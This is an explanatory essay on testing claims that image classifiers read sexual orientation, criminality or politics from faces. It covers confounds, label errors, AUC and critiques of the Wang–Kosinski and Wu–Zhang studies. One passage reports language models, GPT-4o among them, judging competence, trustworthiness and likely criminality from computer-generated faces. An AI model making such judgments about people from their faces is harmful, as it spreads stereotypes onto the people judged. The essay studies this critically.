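# How to test claims that an AI model sees what people cannot: lessons from inferring sexuality, criminality and politics from faces

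## What the claim says and how it can be wrong

An image classifier is a computer program that sorts pictures into groups, such as cats and dogs, after training on many examples of each. Over the past decade, several research teams have trained classifiers on photographs of faces and reported that they could detect traits most people assume a face does not show. The best-known study is about sexual orientation. *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang's public commentary on their own study, reports that an algorithm given one gay and one straight person told them apart 91% of the time for men and 83% for women, while human judges did little better than chance. Other teams have reported accuracies of 89.5% and 97% at separating photographs of criminals from photographs of non-criminals. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) attributes these results to badly designed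 experiments. *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang, 2023) found that an algorithm could weakly predict how liberal or conservative a person was from a standardised photograph, and that human raters did about as well.

A *superhuman perception claim* is the claim that a model extracts information from an input that people cannot extract from the same input. The usual evidence is that the model scores higher than people do. Even when both scores are calculated correctly, they don't show what the model has detected. Some difference exists between the two groups of photographs, and an evaluator still has to find out whether it is in the faces.

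### How a classifier gets its score

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each dot. A classifier is a formula that turns this grid into a score, using anything from a few thousand to many millions of adjustable settings. Researchers start with pictures that each carry a *label*, a recorded answer such as "gay" or "convicted", which may differ from the trait it stands for. The training program repeatedly scores each picture, compares the score with the label and adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error. Nobody specifies which part of the picture should matter, so the classifier can use any pattern that lowers the error. Bowyer and colleagues give a deliberately silly example in which everyone in the "criminal" pictures wears a black hat and everyone else wears a white one. A classifier could then reach 100% accuracy by using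 hat colour and be useless at detecting criminals.

Kosinski and Wang saved time by starting with existing face-recognition software, which reduces each face to a list of numbers so that it can match two photographs of the same person. They found that these numbers differed in predictable ways between gay and straight faces. The labels "gay" and "straight" still determined which differences their model learned to use.

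A formula with enough settings can memorise its training pictures, so researchers set some pictures aside at the start and compute the score on those. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, for example, Liu and He (2024) split a single collection of photographs at random into three groups, so that no real pattern distinguished them, and trained a network to name each picture's group. When the groups were small enough, the network memorised the training pictures and got 100% of them right, but it got only about 33% of the held-out pictures right, which is the rate expected from guessing among three options. A high score on held-out pictures therefore shows that the model has found a pattern that carries over to pictures outside its training set.

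High accuracy on held-out pictures doesn't mean that the model learned the intended pattern. Held-out and training pictures usually come from a random split of the same collection, so both parts share the collection's flaws. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example, in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons and did very well on held-out images. But the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all separated the two equally well. When Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between shape and position, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position.

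They call such a rule a shortcut, and they retell a story about rats that is based on a colleague's recollection. The rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on the walls. They had seemed to be using subtle differences in the walls' colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision.

Shortcuts in photographs are often harder to find than the one in the stars and moons, which a person can spot as soon as someone points it out. In their main experiment, Liu and He took three large collections of internet pictures, called YFCC, CC and DataComp, and trained a network to name the collection that a picture came from. It was right for 84.7% of held-out pictures. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. By the usual standard this result is superhuman by a wide margin, although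 the task concerns only where somebody got the pictures.

### What AUC measures

The studies report their scores in different units. Accuracy is the share of pictures that the model labels correctly. The politics study uses a correlation (*r*), where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The scores for sexual orientation are given as AUC ("area under the curve"), which is easiest to understand in terms of pairs of people.

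Suppose a team has trained a model to pick out violinists from photographs of faces. Draw one violinist and one non-violinist at random and see which of them gets the higher score. The AUC is the chance that it is the violinist, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_V > s_N) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_V = s_N)$$

Here $s_V$ is the violinist's score and $s_N$ the other person's. Say three violinists score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three other people score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The violinist has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 89%. Guessing gives 50%.

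An AUC is convenient for comparing models because it doesn't depend on how common violinists are or on a cut-off above which the model calls someone a violinist. But an AUC of 91% doesn't mean that a man the model flags has a 91% chance of being gay, because every pair in the test includes exactly one gay man by design.

A difference between groups can be real and still be nearly useless for telling individuals apart. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that 2% of lesbian women (only five women) were over six feet tall, against 0.5% of heterosexual women. But most women in both groups are of ordinary height, so if you pair a lesbian woman with a heterosexual woman and guess that the taller one is lesbian, you are right only 51% of the time. An AUC of 91% requires a much larger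 difference, or many small ones combined, and doesn't show which differences those are.

### Five explanations of a high score

Suppose the violinist model reaches an AUC of 90%, while people shown the same pairs score 52%. The result may be due to a *confound*, which is anything that varies with the label in the data and could produce the accuracy without the claimed signal.

Perhaps the violinists' photographs came from orchestra websites and the others from staff badges, so they were taken with different cameras and shrunk with different software. A model that detects the camera or the software will identify the violinists without using their faces. This is a *source artifact*, a confound created by how somebody collected or processed the pictures. Poor human scores don't rule it out, because people can't see many of these traces.

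Source artifacts seem to explain much of the collection-naming result. Liu and He had suspected such artifacts, so they added noise, blur and colour changes to the pictures. Accuracy stayed mostly between 75% and 81%, and they concluded that the network relied on more than faint traces of processing. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) point to a trace that these changes had left in place. The collections differ in the original size of their pictures, and resizing every picture to one standard format leaves marks that depend on the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks on the same task and then tested them on computer-generated textures with no content. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of the 1,000 textures made at 100 by 100 pixels to DataComp, where that size is common. When Saleknia and Sabokrou weakened the marks by shrinking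 every picture further and then enlarging it again, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%. That is still twice the rate of guessing, so either some marks survived or the collections also differ in content, and probably both are true.

Preparing all the pictures in the same way does not reliably remove traces of where they came from. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) put breast X-rays from three collections through identical preparation, and a model could still tell almost perfectly which collection a scan belonged to. When they added only abnormal scans from the two outside collections to the training data, the AUC on test scans from the home collection fell from 74% to between 62% and 64%, plausibly because a model could do well in training by recognising the outside collections' equipment.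 *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) reports that classifiers given only a small, seemingly blank piece of background from each picture could still name the object in the original picture with above-chance accuracy in every collection tested.

Now suppose the photographs all come from one studio, but the violinists turned up in concert black with their hair tied back. Their clothes and hair are *presentation cues*, which are visible choices by the person pictured. Other examples are glasses, make-up, a beard, an expression and a camera angle. Presentation cues carry real information about people. They can help predict a trait in strangers and on other websites, and someone who wants to hide that trait has good reason to worry about them. But they can't support a claim about *fixed facial features*, meaning the shape of the face itself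 as distinct from grooming, expression, pose and lighting. A different collar would change a violinist's score without changing the shape of the face.

Presentation cues can easily be mistaken for anatomy. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that a phone held low makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, so a habit of taking selfies from below will look like a difference in bone structure. Both sides of the sexual orientation debate accept that the pictures contain presentation cues, but they disagree about how much of the model's score would remain without them. Kosinski and Wang themselves list lighter eye make-up among lesbians and baseball caps among straight men.

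A *demographic proxy* is a different kind of confound. If most of the violinists in the collection are women in their twenties and most of the others are men of fifty, a model that detects age and sex will score well without detecting anything about music. Standardising the photographs won't remove this confound, because age, sex and ethnicity show even in a bare, neutral face. In the politics study, Kosinski and colleagues found that these three alone predicted political orientation at *r* = .23, and sex accounted for nearly all of this. The face algorithm reached .22 after they had removed the influence of all three. A study that hadn't separated the demographic signal from the rest could have credited both to the face.

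The labels may also be wrong. Suppose the team recorded everyone who had ever rented a violin as a violinist. Many of those people are parents renting for their children, so the model may be very good at recognizing parents instead. Random labeling mistakes mostly lower a model's score, so they are a poor explanation for a high one. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous because the model can score well by learning something other than the trait. Bowyer and colleagues note that American police take mugshots at arrest, before any conviction, so a model trained on mugshots as examples of "criminals" is at best learning who gets arrested.

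The remaining explanation is a real signal in fixed facial features. For example, years of gripping a violin from childhood might shift the jaw too slightly for anyone to notice. If a model could still detect the shift in photographs taken with one camera, with plain shirts and neutral expressions, among people matched for age, sex and ethnicity, it would have found something in the face that people miss. The trait need not be inborn, since in this example the habit shaped the jaw. Kosinski and colleagues propose that politics could be linked to faces in this way and in two others: people may grow into the character that others read in their faces, and genes or hormones may affect both face and mind. These proposals are reasons to test for a signal, but they aren't evidence that one exists.

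Several of the five can also operate at once, and Kosinski and colleagues think this is most plausible for politics. An evaluator then asks how much of the score remains as each of the others is removed.

### Physiognomy

Physiognomy, the practice of reading character from the face, goes back at least to ancient Greece. Cesare Lombroso, a nineteenth-century Italian physician, believed he could recognise "born criminals" by marks such as a sloping forehead or a jutting jaw. Bowyer and colleagues note that critics eventually discredited his research for its lack of valid control groups. Nazi officials later measured skulls and noses to sort people by race. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) follows this history up to current image generators, which refuse to infer from a photograph whether someone is gay but will often redraw a face to "look gay". It also counts 66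 countries that criminalise same-sex activity, where a classifier could ruin lives if officials believed in it, even if it didn't work. Claims of this kind can therefore do serious harm whether they are true or false. Lombroso's mistake is a reason to insist on valid control groups, but the history doesn't show whether a particular signal exists or what a well-controlled study would find.

### The order of the tests

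The order matters because the early tests are cheap, and a bad failure in one of them can make the later ones pointless.

1. Split the claim into parts. "The model beats people" and "the signal is in the shape of the face" need different evidence.
2. Check the labels and where the pictures came from. If every violinist's picture has one source and every other picture has another, the score can't be interpreted.
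3. Run a *confound audit*, a planned search for confounds with a test of how much accuracy each can produce alone.
4. Repeat the test with standardised photographs, which remove most presentation cues at the moment the picture is taken.
5. Run an *out-of-distribution test*: try the unchanged model on people, places or equipment that differ from its training data.
6. Measure a *human baseline*, the score of people given the same task, and state how the researchers chose them, what training they had and what information they got.
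7. Bring in the *base rate*, the share of a population that has the trait, and work out the *precision*, the share of people flagged by the model who have it.
8. Decide whether to publish, and what.

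## Split the claim into parts that can be tested

Wang and Kosinski (2018), in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, reported what looks like a single finding. Most readers who accept it are accepting five claims at once:

- The pictures carry a signal, meaning that something in them differs between people with the label "gay" and people with the label "straight".
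- The signal lies in fixed facial features.
- People can't see it.
- It holds for other people and other pictures.
- It has a stated cause, which in this case is exposure to hormones before birth.

Each part of the claim needs different evidence. An AUC clearly above 50% on held-out pictures is enough to show a signal, provided that nobody has pictures in both the training and test sets. Otherwise the model can do well by recognising people whose labels it learned in training. To show that the signal comes from fixed facial features, researchers have to remove the presentation cues, or measure the face in a way that those cues can't affect, and see how much of the score remains. To show that people can't see the signal, they have to test human judges who had the same chance as the model to learn from labelled examples. To show that the result holds for other people and pictures, they have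 to test the unchanged model on photographs from somewhere else. A cause is the hardest to establish, because researchers have to measure the proposed cause, or at least find a prediction that doesn't also follow from the rival explanations.

A signal can exist even when all the other claims are false. In an extreme case, Datta and colleagues took 1,002 computer-generated faces and asked image generators from Google and OpenAI to make each person look gay or look straight, without adding flags, symbols or extra people. Classifiers trained on the results told the two sets apart with 83% to 88% accuracy. When the researchers instead split the "gay" pictures at random into two halves, or did the same with the "straight" ones, the classifiers scored between 50% and 53%, so the difference between the two sets wasn't an artifact of the method. But the people in these pictures don't exist and have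 no sexual orientation, so the classifiers had learned only how two image generators draw a stereotype.

The parts can also be true in other combinations. Liu and He's network identified which collection a picture came from much better than people could, so it used a signal that people mostly couldn't see, but that signal had nothing to do with faces. In the politics study, some signal remained in standardised photographs, but human raters did about as well as the algorithm. If gay and straight people across a whole country tend to groom themselves differently, a model could work on new people and new websites without using the shape of anyone's face. A link between face shape and orientation could also exist among white Americans and nowhere else. The hormone explanation requires the most evidence, because fixed facial features must carry a signal and hormones must be the cause of it.

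Not every conclusion needs all five. In their author note, Kosinski and Wang describe the study as a warning about privacy, and they argue that the threat wouldn't necessarily shrink if grooming, lifestyle and fashion explained all the differences. That seems right, because the warning depends on a signal that carries over to new pictures, and it doesn't matter much whether that signal comes from jaws or eyeliner. Showing that the model relies on eyeliner therefore doesn't refute the warning. But even a convincing warning about privacy is not yet a reason to believe anything about hormones.

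### Is there a signal?

Wang and Kosinski's pictures came from a US dating website. *Can Neural Nets Detect Sexual Orientation?* (Howard, 2017), a data scientist's review of the study, describes how the pictures were filtered. Software discarded those that showed several people, an unclear face or a face turned away from the camera. Paid online workers then removed anyone who looked to them like a child or not white. This left 35,326 pictures of 14,776 people, half of whom were classed as gay based on the partners they were looking for on the site.

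For Study 1a, the main one, the face-recognition software was VGG-Face, a network from the University of Oxford that turns each picture into 4,096 numbers. Wang and Kosinski compressed these to 500 with a standard method called singular value decomposition, which looks for a shorter list that preserves as much of the variation as possible. Then they fitted a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in use, which gives each of the 500 numbers a weight:

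$$P(\text{gay}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_{500}x_{500})}}$$

The $x$'s are the numbers for one picture, and the $b$'s are the weights that the training program adjusts. The probability is close to 1 when the weighted sum is far above zero and close to 0 when it is far below.

They tested the model by cross-validation, which means dividing the data into equal parts, training on all but one, scoring the one left out, and repeating until every part has been scored. Each picture is therefore scored by a model that didn't train on it. With one picture per person, the AUC was 81% for men and 71% for women. With five pictures, it rose to 91% and 83%. Some accounts give 74% for women on one picture, including The Next Web (2017), which covered the study when it first appeared online. The published abstract, reprinted in the blog post *Computerized Gaydar* (2018), gives 71%, so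 the higher figure probably comes from an early draft.

The improvement with five pictures shows that the signal is tied more to the person than to any single picture, but it doesn't show whether the signal comes from facial anatomy. Combining several pictures cancels out whatever was peculiar to one of them, such as a strange shadow or a half-closed eye, and keeps what they have in common. Bone structure is the same in all five, but often so are a beard, a pair of glasses and the height at which the person holds the phone.

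Howard concluded that the study supports a weaker claim than the one in its title: in some situations, a network can tell some photos of gay dating-site users from some photos of straight ones. He objected just as strongly to critics who claimed that AI can't tell whether someone is gay, because the data provided some evidence that it might be able to.

One reanalysis casts doubt on even the weaker claim. *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* (Gelman, 2024) presents a complaint from an anonymous psychologist. The psychologist and a collaborator took the data and code that Wang and Kosinski released, shuffled the data, and repeated the steps that trim the sample to balanced groups. The order shouldn't matter much. Yet across five million reshuffles of the 2022 version of the data, the trimmed sample never contained fewer than 3,760 lesbians, while the paper reports 3,441. After a single reshuffle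 of a later version, every AUC was below 57%. The two concluded that somebody had arranged the data by hand.

Gelman, a statistician, had not run the code. He agreed that the dataset was apparently not assembled quite as Wang and Kosinski described, but he doubted that manual ordering was the only possible explanation. The AUC could also be close to chance simply because the reshuffling separated people's labels from their face numbers. Gelman's post doesn't rule this out, but the discrepancy in the counts is harder to explain away.

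Independent data are better evidence here than arguments about one file. Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*, and Dawei Wang (2022) each used newly collected pictures and, according to Kosinski and Wang, replicated the result. The signal therefore seems fairly likely to be real, even if some of the original figures need correcting.

### Is it in the shape of the face?

Wang and Kosinski's abstract lists both fixed features, such as nose shape, and changeable ones, such as grooming. The dispute is about whether the fixed features contribute much.

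Kosinski and Wang's case begins with their choice of VGG-Face, a network trained to recognise the same person in different photos. Such a network does better if it ignores whatever changes between photos, such as expression, so in their author note they describe it as trained to focus on "fixed facial features that cannot be easily altered". They had a good reason to use it, because a network trained from scratch on the dating pictures could have used anything in them.

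But training of this kind rewards a network for telling people apart, and doesn't force it to discard everything else. Some presentation cues even help with the task, since a man who wears glasses in one picture probably wears them in the next. With 4,096 numbers per face, there is plenty of room for other information, and the logistic regression will put weight on any of it that varies with the label. Howard cites an analysis by Tom White of Victoria University, who found that the same network's numbers contain information about expressions, which are temporary. They separate happy faces from neutral ones with an AUC of 92%, and happy from sad with 96%. White's result shows that this information was available to the orientation model, but not that the model used it.

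In Study 1b, Wang and Kosinski tested which parts of the picture mattered by covering one part at a time and recording how much the model's output changed. They drew the results as a heat map, with red for the areas that mattered most. The red areas were on the face, and the background was blue. This is decent evidence that the model wasn't relying on backgrounds such as bedrooms or beaches. But the test can't separate the effect of an eye's shape from that of the make-up around it, because a patch that covers one also covers the other. Howard adds that the map doesn't show how much more the red areas mattered than the blue ones, or in what way.

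Study 1c produced the pictures that most newspapers printed. Wang and Kosinski took the faces that the model rated most and least likely to be gay and averaged each set into a composite. The composite gay man had a narrower jaw, a longer nose, a larger forehead and less facial hair than the composite straight man, while the composite lesbian had a larger jaw and a smaller forehead than the composite straight woman. Howard objects that this part involves no rigorous analysis, just looking at the results. The composites also count against the argument from VGG-Face. They differ in eye make-up, smiling, necklines and the shadows of baseball caps, and there would be little reason for this if the numbers the model used to rate the faces really left out passing details. The model may have used only jaws, and the caps may have appeared because they go with jaws, but that would be a strange coincidence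 to rely on.

Study 3 is the best evidence for fixed features. Software marked the positions of landmarks on each face, such as points along the jaw and around the eyes, nose and mouth. A new classifier received only those positions, so it had no information about skin, hair colour or eyeshadow. According to the author note, the outline of the face alone gave over 70% accuracy for men and over 60% for women.

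That removes many presentation cues at once, but not expression, head tilt or camera angle. These would only add noise and lower the score if gay and straight users posed in the same variety of ways. But if their habits differed on average, the landmarks would show those habits as differences in face shape, as in Agüera y Arcas and colleagues' example of selfies taken from below. We can't tell from Study 3 which was the case, because nobody controlled how people took the pictures.

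### Do hormones explain it?

The prenatal hormone theory holds that male fetuses exposed to too little androgen (hormones, such as testosterone, that drive male development) tend to become gay men, and that female fetuses exposed to too much tend to become lesbians. Androgens also contribute to the differences between men's and women's faces. The theory therefore predicts that, on average, gay men will have somewhat feminine faces and lesbians somewhat masculine ones. Kosinski and Wang say the theory is widely accepted, but Howard quotes the sociologist Greggor Mattson, who denies this.

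In Study 2, Wang and Kosinski tested this prediction using a model that distinguishes women from men and can also rate how female any face looks. The differences went in the predicted direction, but the femininity score alone identified the gay person with an accuracy of only 57% for men and 58% for women.

A rough calculation shows how little of the main result this accounts for. Suppose that the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. Then

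$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how spread out a group is), and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For men, an AUC of 57% corresponds to a distance of about 0.25, and the full model's 81% to about 1.24. If femininity is unrelated to the model's other cues within each group, the squares of the distances add up, so the other cues on their own would have

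$$d_{\text{rest}} = \sqrt{1.24^2 - 0.25^2} \approx 1.2$$

By this calculation, removing femininity from the model would lower its AUC for men by about half a percentage point, to about 80.5%. For women, the AUC would fall from 71% to about 70%. The assumptions are crude, and a better measure of femininity might account for more, but it would have to be much better before the hormone theory's prediction explained most of the signal.

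The 57% doesn't have to come from anatomy either. Make-up and beards help distinguish women's faces from men's, so a femininity score may pick them up too. Kosinski and Wang report that the gay users in their sample were gender-atypical in grooming and expression as well as in face shape. Someone who believed only in the grooming differences would also have expected gay men's pictures to look a little more feminine. If this outcome were 90% likely under the hormone theory and 80% likely under a purely social explanation, observing it should shift the odds toward the hormone theory by a factor of only 9/8.

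Gelman, Mattson and Simpson make a similar point about brightness in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (2018). Wang and Kosinski had noticed that brighter faces were more likely to belong to gay men, and suggested this might be because straight men have more testosterone. Gelman and his co-authors reply that gay men may be more likely to edit their pictures, a common practice on dating sites. They agree that the classification results are interesting but think the data provide no evidence about the origins of sexual orientation.

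Wang and Kosinski have partly backed away from their claim about the hormone theory. KQED's *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication* quotes a 2017 draft in which they wrote that the results "provide strong support" for the theory. The published abstract uses the milder "consistent with", but it also presents the findings as an advance in understanding the origins of sexual orientation. By the 2022 version of their author note, they were insisting that the study "is not about sexual orientation or its origins".

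That retreat would be sensible if they had dropped the theory altogether, but they now use it to defend the classifier. In the same note, they answer the worry that the model relies on something other than the face by pointing out, "perhaps most importantly", that the differences fit the hormone theory. The fit is also too loose for this purpose, since a model that relied on grooming would have produced much the same pattern.

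A proper test would need information that a dating site can't supply. Researchers could, for example, measure hormone levels before birth, photograph the same people as adults under standard conditions, and see whether the hormone levels predict both their sexual orientation and the facial differences the model uses.

### The facial width-to-height ratio

Wang and Kosinski also cited the facial width-to-height ratio as a link between hormones and behaviour. The ratio is the distance between the cheekbones divided by the height of part of the face, often from the upper lip to the brow. Early studies found that men with high ratios were more aggressive in sport and in laboratory tasks. The usual explanation assumed that a high ratio is a male trait that evolved because it helped men compete with each other or attract women. If so, men should have higher ratios than women.

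*A popular facial metric for predicting male aggression fails a major test* (Petrova, September 2026) reports on a re-evaluation that found no appreciable difference of this kind. The re-evaluation, *Updating evidence on facial metrics* (Jones, Kordsmeyer and colleagues, 2025), used 1,949 laboratory photographs from nine earlier projects, showing 818 men and 1,131 women facing the camera with neutral expressions. Researchers have never agreed on where the height of the face starts and ends, so Jones and colleagues calculated the ratio in five ways. They also adjusted for body height and weight.

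The ratio was slightly higher in women for all five versions, by 0.037 on average, with a 94% probability that the true figure lies between 0.021 and 0.051. But a camera's focal length, which changes with zoom, can alter the ratio in photographs of the same person by more than this, so Jones and colleagues treat the difference as negligible. Body weight mattered at least as much as sex. An increase of one standard deviation in weight was associated with a ratio 0.048 higher, so some earlier findings that linked wide faces to aggression in men may have reflected body weight.

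This removes one piece of evidence for the hormone argument, but it doesn't show that hormones have no effect on the face. Jones and colleagues measured neither hormones nor behaviour. They also found that men's faces, compared on width alone, are wider than women's by about half a standard deviation after adjusting for body size. Their second estimate of that gap, from 305 people whose upper bodies they had also measured, was nearly two standard deviations. This estimate is less reliable because all the women came from one set of photographs and all the men from another, so differences in how the two projects took their pictures could account for some of the gap.

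*One measurable feature of a leader's face predicted whether they'd start a military conflict* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of 1,761 world leaders across six decades. Those with wider facial proportions were slightly more likely to start military action, especially in their first few years in office. This doesn't contradict Jones and colleagues, because a facial proportion can predict behaviour without differing between men and women. The claim is that a signal exists. Its cause could be hormones, but it could also be body weight or the way photographers take pictures of leaders.

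### The study offered for each claim

Wang and Kosinski numbered their studies in a different order from the five claims, and some studies bear on more than one claim. The table matches each claim with the main evidence they offered for it.

| Claim | Study offered | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pictures carry a signal | 1a: classifier on VGG-Face numbers | AUC of 81% for men and 71% for women on one picture | Reanalysts could not reproduce the sample counts or the AUC from the released data |
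| The signal lies in fixed facial features | 1b: heat maps; 1c: composites; 3: landmarks | The model used the face more than the background; the outline alone gave over 70% for men and over 60% for women | Expression, camera angle and grooming can affect the results |
| People can't see it | 4: human judges | 61% for men and 54% for women | The judges had no labelled examples to learn from |
| It holds for other people and pictures | 5: Facebook pictures | Accuracy similar to that on the dating site, according to Kosinski and Wang | The test included no straight men's Facebook pictures |
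| Prenatal hormones cause it | 2: femininity score | 57% for men and 58% for women | Most of the signal is something else, and grooming predicts the same pattern |

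## Check the labels and where the pictures came from

A classifier learns to predict its label, so an evaluator should start by finding out what the label records. Bowyer and colleagues show how hard this can be by asking which of five imaginary photographs of one person a researcher should label "criminal". In Image A, the person has never thought of committing a crime. In Image B, they have thought of a perfect crime and intend to commit it. By Image C, they have committed it and got away with it. They are in prison in Image D and free again in Image E.

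Every answer commits the researcher to a theory about faces. Labelling all five "criminal" assumes that some people are born criminals and that their faces show it before they have done anything. Labelling only B to E assumes that the intention changed the face. Starting at C assumes that the act changed it, and starting at D assumes that the conviction did, in which case the researcher also has to decide whether release changes it back. The law can also change while a face stays the same. Marital rape, for example, became a crime in the American states between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s.

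Bowyer and colleagues conclude that a general algorithm for this task is impossible, but their example doesn't support a conclusion that strong. A researcher could define the label as "convicted of a crime by the age of 50", which would cover all five images, and ask whether people with that label look slightly different on average. They might, for instance because fetal alcohol spectrum disorders can affect both the face and behaviour, although Bowyer and colleagues note that the vast majority of criminals have no such condition. The example does establish that a model's output can't show what someone has done, because the same face gets the same score before and after the crime.

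Researchers use whatever an institution has recorded, which for criminality is usually an arrest or a conviction. Neither is the same as guilt. Bowyer and colleagues searched the documentation of one widely available mugshot collection for the words "criminal", "convicted" and "guilty", and found none of them. Labelling everyone with a mugshot a criminal would include Rosa Parks. A conviction is better evidence than an arrest, but about 95% of American convictions rest on a plea deal, and innocent people sometimes accept one. Among people whom the courts later exonerated, 15% had pleaded guilty, as had 66% of those exonerated of drug crimes. The "non-criminal" group contains errors too, since nobody can check that everyone in it has never committed a crime.

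Some of these errors may depend on the defendant's face. Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from a 2017 course, cites evidence that juries convict unattractive defendants more often than attractive ones. A model trained on convictions could therefore learn which faces make a bad impression in court. It would predict new convictions quite well without identifying who had committed a crime.

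### Real traits and impressions

Some labels openly record what people think of a face. In *Knowing You at First Glance*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model called GlanceFace to predict Myers-Briggs personality types from faces alone. These types sort people on four either-or scales, such as introvert or extravert. The pictures came from four large face collections, and the labels came from the Personality Database, a website where users vote on other people's types. Chen and colleagues trained the model on 568,675 pictures of 3,092 people and tested it on 216 others. When they combined all the pictures of each person, the AUC averaged 74% across the four scales.

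GlanceFace predicts how people voted on the personality of the person pictured. Chen and colleagues say its outputs reflect "perceived impressions rather than intrinsic personality". The votes may not even be first impressions, because many of the people in these collections are celebrities and the voters may have been thinking of their interviews and film roles.

An impression of a real person might happen to be right. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, ruled this out by using mostly computer-generated faces, which belong to nobody. Earlier researchers had asked people to rate many faces, worked out which features made a face look competent or trustworthy, and produced versions of each face with more or less of those features. Lehr and colleagues showed a language model two versions of a face that differed by two, four or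 six standard deviations on one such trait, and asked which person was, for example, more competent. They counted how often the model chose the face that people would tend to choose. They ran 13 experiments with four models and nearly 8,000 trials.

OpenAI's GPT-4o made the expected choice in 87.83% of trials on competence and 72.67% on trustworthiness. It was more consistent when the faces differed more. On competence, the rate was 98% for the most different pairs and 70% for the most similar. When Lehr and colleagues also asked which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to run a Ponzi scheme, GPT-4o picked the less trustworthy-looking face 68.70% of the time. Newer models were no less prone to these judgments. On competence, GPT-5 made the expected choice in 94.33% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in 95.67% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in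 89.00%.

These scores look superhuman too. Lehr and colleagues used people's ratings of the same faces to estimate that a person would make the expected choice on competence only about 63% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the people had rated faces one at a time and the models were prompted to rely on their instincts when unsure. But the expected answer summarises many people's ratings, so a model that has learned the average impression can predict it better than a single person, whose taste may differ from the average. That would not show that the model had detected competence, because the faces in the pictures have no actual competence to detect.

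An evaluator should therefore ask whether the people who assigned the labels had seen the faces, or knew enough about the people pictured for appearance to have influenced the labels. The website's voters had probably seen them, and judges and jurors usually have. In Wang and Kosinski's study, users labeled themselves, so the labels don't depend on how a stranger judges someone's face, though they can still be wrong.

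### Police photographs and web photographs

The study that reported 89.5% accuracy at recognising criminals has problems with both its labels and the sources of its pictures. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) reprints the study with replies to critics. Wu and Zhang used ID-style photographs of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55, with no facial hair or visible scars. They labelled 730 of the men as criminals. Chinese police had published pictures of 330 of them as wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied pictures of the other 400 under a confidentiality agreement. A web crawler collected the pictures of the remaining 1,126 men.

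By this description, nearly half of the "criminals" were only suspects, although the paper elsewhere calls them convicted. The numbers of offenders don't add up either, since 235 violent and 536 non-violent offenders make 771 people, not 730.

Wu and Zhang removed the backgrounds, shrank each face to 80 by 80 pixels, converted it to greyscale and gave all the pictures the same overall range of brightness. They then trained four kinds of classifier. The best, a convolutional neural network (a type designed for images), reached an accuracy of 89.51% and an AUC of 95.4%. It did much better than calling every man a non-criminal, which would have been right 61% of the time because the groups were unequal.

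Every picture of a "criminal" came through the police, and every other picture came from the web. Bowyer and colleagues point out that any difference between the two kinds of picture will separate the labels perfectly. Such differences are likely, judging by Wu and Zhang's own description. The criminals' pictures were government-issued ID photographs, while organisations such as law firms and real estate companies had taken most of the others for their websites. The police pictures were not chosen to make a good impression, but pictures for websites usually are, as Calling Bullshit notes.

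Hashemi and Hall (2020) write in *Retraction Note* that they retracted the study that reported 97% because they had not sought approval from their ethics committee before using people's biometric data. The note doesn't mention confounds in the pictures, so someone who knows only about the retraction could miss this scientific problem.

Their "criminals" were 5,000 mugshots from a collection held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and their "non-criminals" were 5,000 pictures from five research collections. At first sight the two groups seem well matched. All the pictures were front views with neutral expressions, and Hashemi and Hall had cropped them to the face, converted them to greyscale where necessary and resized them to 128 by 128 dots. Bowyer and colleagues nevertheless found several differences that matched the label perfectly:

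| | "Criminal" pictures | "Non-criminal" pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Source | NIST collection | Five other collections |
| What the camera photographed | A printed photograph | A live person |
| Camera | One Kodak model | Various cameras |
| File format | PNG | JPG |
| Original colour | Greyscale | Colour, which the researchers converted |

If a classifier can detect even one of these differences reliably, it can get every picture right. For example, PNG files keep the value of every pixel, while JPG files discard fine detail to save space, which leaves marks that can survive later editing. Hashemi and Hall noticed that the sources differed, but thought this "might have slightly contributed" to the accuracy. Bowyer and colleagues think it explains all of the accuracy. Women also made up 4% of the "criminals" and 25% of the others, but this probably mattered much less, because the network did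 about as well when Hashemi and Hall used only men.

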